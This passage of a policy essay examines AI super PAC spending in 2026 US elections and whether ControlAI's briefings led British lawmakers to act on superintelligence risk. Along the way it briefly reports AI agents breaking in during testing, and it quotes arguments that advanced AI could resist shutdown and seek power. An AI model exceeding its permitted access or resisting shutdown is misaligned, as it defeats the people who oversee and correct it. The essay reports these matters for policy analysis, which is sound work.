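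The industry was divided, though. Leading the Future, the larger network, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the biggest donors. Public First, which has received a lot of money from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Altogether, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The table below also draws on *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

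| Race | Who spent what | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th district, Democratic primary | Leading the Future, over $8.1 million against Alex Bores; Public First, about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future, $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st district | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in the primary | Buckhout lost in November |
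| Colorado 8th district | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd district | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques in the primary | Marques lost in November |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First, $263,000 for Pete Ricketts in the primary | Ricketts won in November |

White gives a lower figure for South Carolina, nearly $4.1 million. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, had called her "Data Center Darline".

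Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the state's RAISE Act on AI safety. The side that wanted safeguards outspent its opponents by almost two to one, but Bores lost the nomination to Micah Lasher. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and shared some of Bores's concerns, so the result does not look like a clear victory for Leading the Future.

The results in Colorado and Nebraska show that a donor's general aims may reveal little about a particular race. Evans left the House's April demonstration alarmed by what AI could do without its safeguards, but the network that wants stronger safeguards spent money to remove him. The network also supported Ricketts, whom *What Washington Says About AGI* lists as concerned only about losing an AI race to China.

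Most of the Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost, but so did many other Republicans that night, so the losses don't show that AI money repels voters. A high success rate wouldn't have shown that it attracts them either. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t*, explains this using Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network. Fairshake backed the winner in 86 of 93 races (92%). Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites but only ten of the 18 competitive ones, and about half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost. Leading the Future also spent most of its general election money on safe seats.

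Donations to safe candidates can still buy goodwill, and a super PAC may not need to win many races if members are afraid of becoming its next target. White thinks that fear gave the cryptocurrency groups much of their influence in Congress, and that they now have less influence. A state legislator who sees that Leading the Future spent $8.1 million against Bores might decide not to pursue an AI safety bill, and nobody would count that as an effect of the spending.

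The AI industry seems to have been disappointed with the results of its political spending. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that the industry's super PACs were changing tactics by late October in response to hostility from voters in both parties. The same month, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future has just over $20 million left, according to Stan. That would pay for two more campaigns like the one against Bores.

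### Why growth is a legitimate priority

A lawmaker who puts growth first may fully understand the warning, although some campaigners treat economic priorities as an obstacle that a good briefing should remove. Representatives are supposed to care about what voters care about, and more than 80% of Americans in the AP-NORC poll named the cost of living. Poverty and untreated illness also harm people every year, and experts don't dispute that these problems exist.

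Small differences in growth also add up. Suppose AI adds half a percentage point to growth each year. After five years, a £3 trillion economy would be about £75 billion a year larger than it would otherwise have been, and a government that collects a third of that in tax would have £25 billion a year more for hospitals, pensions or the AI Security Institute. Some places need the investment more than others. Mamo had just watched data centres lose almost everywhere, but still opposed a national ban because "there are parts of the country that are looking for economic development".

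The strength of this argument depends on the risk of extinction. The gain in this example is 2.5% of the economy. If getting it required accepting a 2.6% chance of extinction within the term, the expected loss of output would be about the same as the gain, even without counting the deaths. For a lawmaker who puts the risk at 0.1%, the gain would be 25 times the expected loss of output. Counting the deaths would narrow that gap, but it is easy to see why a conscientious person who finds the sceptical experts more convincing would choose growth.

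Lawmakers rarely have to choose between economic growth and heeding the warnings, because much of the promised growth doesn't require superintelligence. A hospital that uses AI to read scans, or a council that uses it to answer routine letters, needs a reliable system for a narrow task. Even ControlAI's statement welcomes such specialised AI. The conflict concerns the most capable general systems, which their developers expect to bring the largest economic gains and which people fear losing control of.

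Even there, some cautious measures would slow growth far more than others. Requiring a company to report serious incidents has very little effect. Making it wait a few months before it uses a much stronger model to build the next one has more, and a permanent ban on superintelligence might prevent an enormous amount of growth if developers could have made it safe. An MP could ask the company whether the 500 jobs depend on systems that such a rule would cover. Jobs at a warehouse, a call centre or a hospital supplier probably don't.

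## Does better knowledge lead lawmakers to act?

Britain is the best place to check whether lawmakers who learn about extinction risk then act on it. ControlAI began briefing British parliamentarians in September 2024, so some of them have had time to act. Parliamentarians have since held two debates in the House of Lords, proposed an amendment and a bill, and written to the Prime Minister. None of this has changed the law. The government has moved some way towards the campaigners' view of the danger, but it gives other reasons for doing so.

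### Two debates in the Lords

Lord Fairfax opened the debate of 8 January 2026 by thanking ControlAI for its help with his speech. According to Hansard's *AI Systems* (2026), he asked the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction, to prevent anyone from developing it in Britain, and to champion an international agreement against it. Connor Leahy had made nearly the same three requests to Canadian MPs five weeks earlier, so it is fairly clear that they came from ControlAI.

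Fairfax's concern was much older. He told the Lords that a book by an Oxford astrophysicist had interested him in the subject when he was young, and that he had spoken about it in the House in his twenties and again two years earlier. ControlAI seems to have given a list of demands and some recent facts to a peer who was already convinced. In his speech, Fairfax said superintelligent systems "simply would not allow us to pull the plug out" and mentioned the film *Ex Machina*, but he didn't explain why a machine would resist its makers.

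Three weeks later Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, who also thanked ControlAI, asked about plans for an international moratorium on superintelligence. Ten members spoke before the minister, according to Hansard (2026), and several understood the argument well. Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, summarised Russell's argument in one sentence, describing how a system might learn that resources, influence and protection from shutdown help it reach its long-term goals.

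Strasburger also made an important mistake in defining misaligned systems as ones "whose goals have been changed", which implies tampering. The worry is that developers can't reliably set the goals in the first place. He also said that in a 2022 survey, most AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. In the larger 2023 survey, at least half of those who answered one version of the question said 5% or less.

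Lord Clement-Jones made the most useful point about policy, because he identified the part of it that the extinction argument contradicts. British ministers mostly regulate how people use AI, through existing bodies such as Ofcom, the communications regulator. He argued that this fails for a system more intelligent than its regulator, because people would already have lost control of it. Briefings may have contributed little to this argument, since he has co-chaired Parliament's all-party group on AI for nine years, but he also repeated ControlAI's lines about AI systems being grown and Amodei's 3%.

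The speakers knew the argument but didn't agree on a remedy. Five of the ten supported a moratorium or a ban, including the Bishop of Hereford, who drew on Thomas Aquinas to argue that intelligence without love or wisdom can do great harm. The other five had doubts. Baroness Neville-Jones feared "a catastrophe for humanity" but saw no prospect of a moratorium while Trump was president. Lord Tarassenko, who had consulted colleagues at the AI Security Institute, said a moratorium would be unenforceable. He wanted an ethics commission and a consultation on whether to give the institute a legal right to test companies' models.

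Lord Markham, a Conservative, called a risk of "10% or so" significant but still opposed a one-sided pause. He said superintelligence would take far fewer resources than a nuclear weapon and be easier to hide, so North Korea or al-Qaeda might build it first. This is doubtful, at least for now. Eight months later, a British minister said the UK lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence.

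Baroness Lloyd replied that existing regulators were already acting and that the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models. She said she couldn't speculate about further legislation, and neither accepted nor ruled out a moratorium. She finished by mentioning the government's £500 million fund for AI start-ups and its five growth zones.

### An amendment, a bill and a letter

In *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (LabourList, 2025), the Labour MP Alex Sobel reminded his party that its manifesto had promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. More than a year after the election there was still no bill, which Sobel blamed on "competing priorities".

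Sobel also proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill to protect services such as hospitals and water supplies. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says the amendment defines superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Amending a government bill is a sensible tactic, because the bill already has time in Parliament. But the definition covers what a system can do, not how intelligent it is, so after the July break-in a lawyer could argue that OpenAI's agents had already met the first two conditions.

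On 8 September 2026 Sobel introduced a separate bill, using a procedure that lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law. The draft text, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence and create powers to monitor and restrict work that leads to it. ControlAI wrote it with Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

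Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. Stan reports that they included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. Serving ministers could hardly have signed without resigning, because they have to defend government policy in public.

ControlAI already had over 125 supporters for its milder statement. If everyone who signed the letter was one of them, a little over half of them later backed a ban. The others may have disagreed with a ban or missed the email.

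The bill has almost no chance of becoming law. Bills from individual members rarely do, because Parliament gives them so little time (Out-Law News, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). Its second reading, when MPs first debate a bill's principles, was due on 13 November, but they probably didn't debate it that day. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, called a debate on 19 November the first. It may not have been, since Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, had announced one for 26 October.

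Sobel's amendment doesn't seem to have got into the cybersecurity bill either. By 12 October the bill had reached the Lords, and the government was still considering what to add about loss of control.

### The government's answers

The government told journalists that Sobel's bill was not the right approach. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers were still open to narrower measures on national security.

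The day before Sobel introduced the bill, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, gave MPs the government's view. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, said that all the summer's incidents with AI agents arose in testing or development, and that good security and monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented" them. He mentioned £115 million for two programmes, one on biosecurity and the other on responding to incidents involving AI agents. He didn't mention superintelligence or extinction in the statement.

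If ordinary security would have stopped the agents, the obvious response to the summer's incidents alone is better security rather than a ban. This reasoning is weaker against the extinction argument, which is about future systems that could defeat ordinary security.

*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that Narayan said at the Labour conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the infrastructure and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model. He therefore wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a technology lawyer, replied that this overstated the law. Copyright owners can sue a developer who trains a model on unlicensed material, but developers may train models on material they have licensed.

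The point about infrastructure is stronger, but it supports both sides. If nobody can build superintelligence in Britain, a British ban would prevent little and cost British companies little. ControlAI wants the ban mainly as a first step towards an international agreement.

The government's position soon shifted a little. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, that the "full range of potential interventions" was still under consideration. On 12 October, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) said the government was considering how the cybersecurity bill could deal with the risk of losing control of AI, such as by having organisations report near misses. Such reports would help officials learn from incidents but wouldn't stop anyone from building a dangerous system.

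On 30 November Burnham gave a parliamentary committee four principles for an international discussion (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The first is that people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. The second is that developers should report risks and incidents, and the third is that independent experts should check the developers' work, perhaps from inside the companies. The fourth is that AI should do as much good as possible, and that developers should keep powerful models away from people who would misuse them. The first three are close to what many people who warn about loss of control have asked for, but the principles do not include a ban.

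### Did the briefings cause any of this?

Four things would have to be true for ControlAI's briefings to have produced these steps:

1. The briefings came before the steps.
2. The people who acted had received a briefing or had worked with the campaign.
3. Their demands matched what the campaign wanted.
4. Without the campaign they would have done nothing, or would have acted later or differently.

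The first three hold for most of what backbenchers did, but the fourth is harder to show because each time there was also another pressure toward the same action.

| Step | Link to ControlAI | Rival causes |
|---|---|---|
| Lords debate, 8 January | Fairfax had its help with the speech | MI5's warning; his own long interest |
| Lords debate, 29 January | Hunt and Baroness Foster thanked it | Public warnings by Amodei and the AI Security Institute |
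| Sobel's bill, 8 September | It wrote the text | The summer's incidents |
| Letter, 11 September | It published the letter | The summer's incidents |
| Plans for the cybersecurity bill, 12 October | Sobel's amendment concerned the same bill | The incidents; advice from officials |
| Burnham's principles, 30 November | No direct link | The institute's letter; AI companies; other leaders |

The link is weaker for steps closer to the government. Burnham told the committee that his intervention came from the AI Security Institute and from conversations with AI companies and other leaders. His account is plausible, since the institute's letter had arrived the day before, though a Prime Minister may prefer to credit officials over a campaign whose bill he has rejected.

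The letter from the 70 parliamentarians may have had some influence on foreign policy. It asked for a ban and for British leadership through the G20. The government refused the ban but did something close to the second request. In a written answer on 27 November, the Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore said AI would be at the heart of its G20 presidency. But other governments were also acting on AI. *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) responds to a joint statement by heads of state on the control of frontier AI.

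Lawmakers also get ideas from other sources, including books. An MP who opened a debate on AI safety in December 2025 thanked the writer of the book *Driven to Extinction*, according to Westminster Brief. Some demands for a new law have little to do with extinction, even when they come soon after a scare. The News International's *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026) linked the human rights committee's call for an AI bill to market panic about extinction, but the committee's report concentrates on other dangers.

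ControlAI's advisers use experts' warnings as evidence in their briefings, so the briefings and the rival causes aren't fully separate. A bill might have needed both someone to draft it and a newspaper warning to attract a sponsor. ControlAI very probably determined the wording of Sobel's bill and recruited many of its supporters, but the incidents and the institute's advice explain the government's shift better than ControlAI's work does.

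### Slow influence and sudden openings

Research on how governments use evidence offers two partial explanations. Carol Weiss, an American sociologist, argued in the late 1970s that a study seldom settles a particular decision. In her account, ideas reach officials gradually from many sources and change how they see a problem, and the officials often can't say who persuaded them.

The change in Narayan's language may be an example of what Weiss described. In May 2026 an MP asked how the government would ensure companies developed AI responsibly. According to Westminster Brief, Narayan mentioned the AI Security Institute, a private industry that checks AI systems, and regulation at the point of use. By October he was discussing loss of control as something a law might cover. The briefings could have contributed, along with officials, peers and the news. But Weiss's account fits almost any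 slow change, so it can't show that the briefings mattered. Weiss also warned that false ideas can spread in the same way as true ones, and Strasburger's definition of misalignment may be one of the false ones.

The American political scientist John Kingdon proposed a faster mechanism in 1984. In his account, problems, proposed solutions and political events develop largely separately. Occasionally they come together in a "window" of opportunity, when people with a solution ready try to get it adopted. The window usually closes soon.

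September 2026 fits this well. The incidents had supplied a problem, Burnham's government was new and had brought its AI minister into the Cabinet, and ControlAI had a finished bill. This helps explain the timing, but ministers preferred their own solution, a cybersecurity bill already in Parliament. The G20 presidency is a predictable opening, so both sides have time to prepare.

### Canada, Europe and the United States

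Canadian lawmakers have had private briefings as well as the long series of hearings on superintelligence. In June 2026 more than 30 of them called for an international treaty, but none of the Senate committee's recommendations that month mentioned superintelligence. As in Britain, individual members were quicker to take a public position than an official body was.

The European Union shows that a legislature can create useful powers over frontier AI without most of its members having studied the risk of extinction. It adopted the AI Act in 2024, before ControlAI began its British briefings, and the Act gives officials legal powers over the most capable models that Britain's institute still lacks. The Act's preamble repeats the Bletchley Declaration's phrase about control and "alignment with human intent", but the Commission had proposed the Act in 2021 mainly to protect safety and fundamental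 rights, and lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models later.

A member of the European Parliament who is convinced of the risk can't introduce a bill on superintelligence, because in nearly all cases only the Commission can propose EU laws. In Germany, the AI Act already covers frontier models and the Commission enforces those rules, so members of the Bundestag may achieve more by pressing their government to act in Brussels. Breese notes that laws on superintelligence have been proposed in the EU, Britain and the United States, but that no country has passed one.

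The American bills show that belief and action are only loosely connected. The bill from Sanders and Casar would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sanders's office says the department would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting a command to shut down. The Associated Press reports that the bill carries penalties of up to 20 years in prison and faces "long odds" in a Republican Congress.

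The bill would count a system as superintelligent if it exceeded human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The sponsors could narrow the definition, but it might then miss a system that is dangerous because it excels at hacking, even though it is mediocre at everything else.

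Senator Blumenthal is probably the best American example of a lawmaker who learned about the risk and then acted. In May 2023 he misread Altman's fears. He then heard from Russell and Bengio, and that September he and Hawley proposed licences. In 2025 they introduced a bill to require federal testing. Congress hasn't passed either proposal.

Obernolte, by contrast, had dismissed talk of a robot takeover but still released a draft law on frontier models with Trahan. Lawmakers can evidently have reasons to regulate these systems other than the risk of a takeover.

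### Why an informed member may do nothing

Some members lack a practical way to act. A backbench MP can introduce a bill but can't make the government give it time. In October Lord Nagaraju asked whether the Lords would try out a regular question session on AI. Lord Ponsonby, the Senior Deputy Speaker, said in a written answer that there were no plans for one, because peers could already ask urgent and written questions. More peers could probably use these, but a question can only get a minister to explain a policy.

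Party discipline has hardly been tested so far. A Labour MP who signs a letter annoys the whips, who manage the party's votes, but one who votes against the government may miss out on promotion or even be removed from the parliamentary party. MPs haven't yet had to choose whether to defy the government over Sobel's bill, so the 70 signatures don't show how many votes it would get if the government opposed it.

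Other members have more urgent things to do. Sobel, who supports regulation, spoke of competing priorities in a government that had already promised to act. A manifesto commitment can go unfulfilled for years if no deadline forces a decision and few voters complain.

Campaigners shouldn't mistake disagreement over the remedy for ignorance. Tarassenko knew more about AI than most of the peers who wanted a moratorium, and his proposal to consider legal powers for the AI Security Institute could also reduce the risk. A member who thinks a ban is unenforceable may do more good by working on a measure that could pass than by signing a letter.

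The belief that someone else is dealing with the problem is probably the easiest to correct. An MP who took Narayan's remark about an existing ban literally would see no need for another. Frequent praise for the AI Security Institute can also be reassuring, although the institute has only advisory powers, as Clement-Jones told the Lords. An MP could ask ministers who has the legal power to halt the training of a dangerous model in Britain, a subject the Commons business committee covered in its November report.
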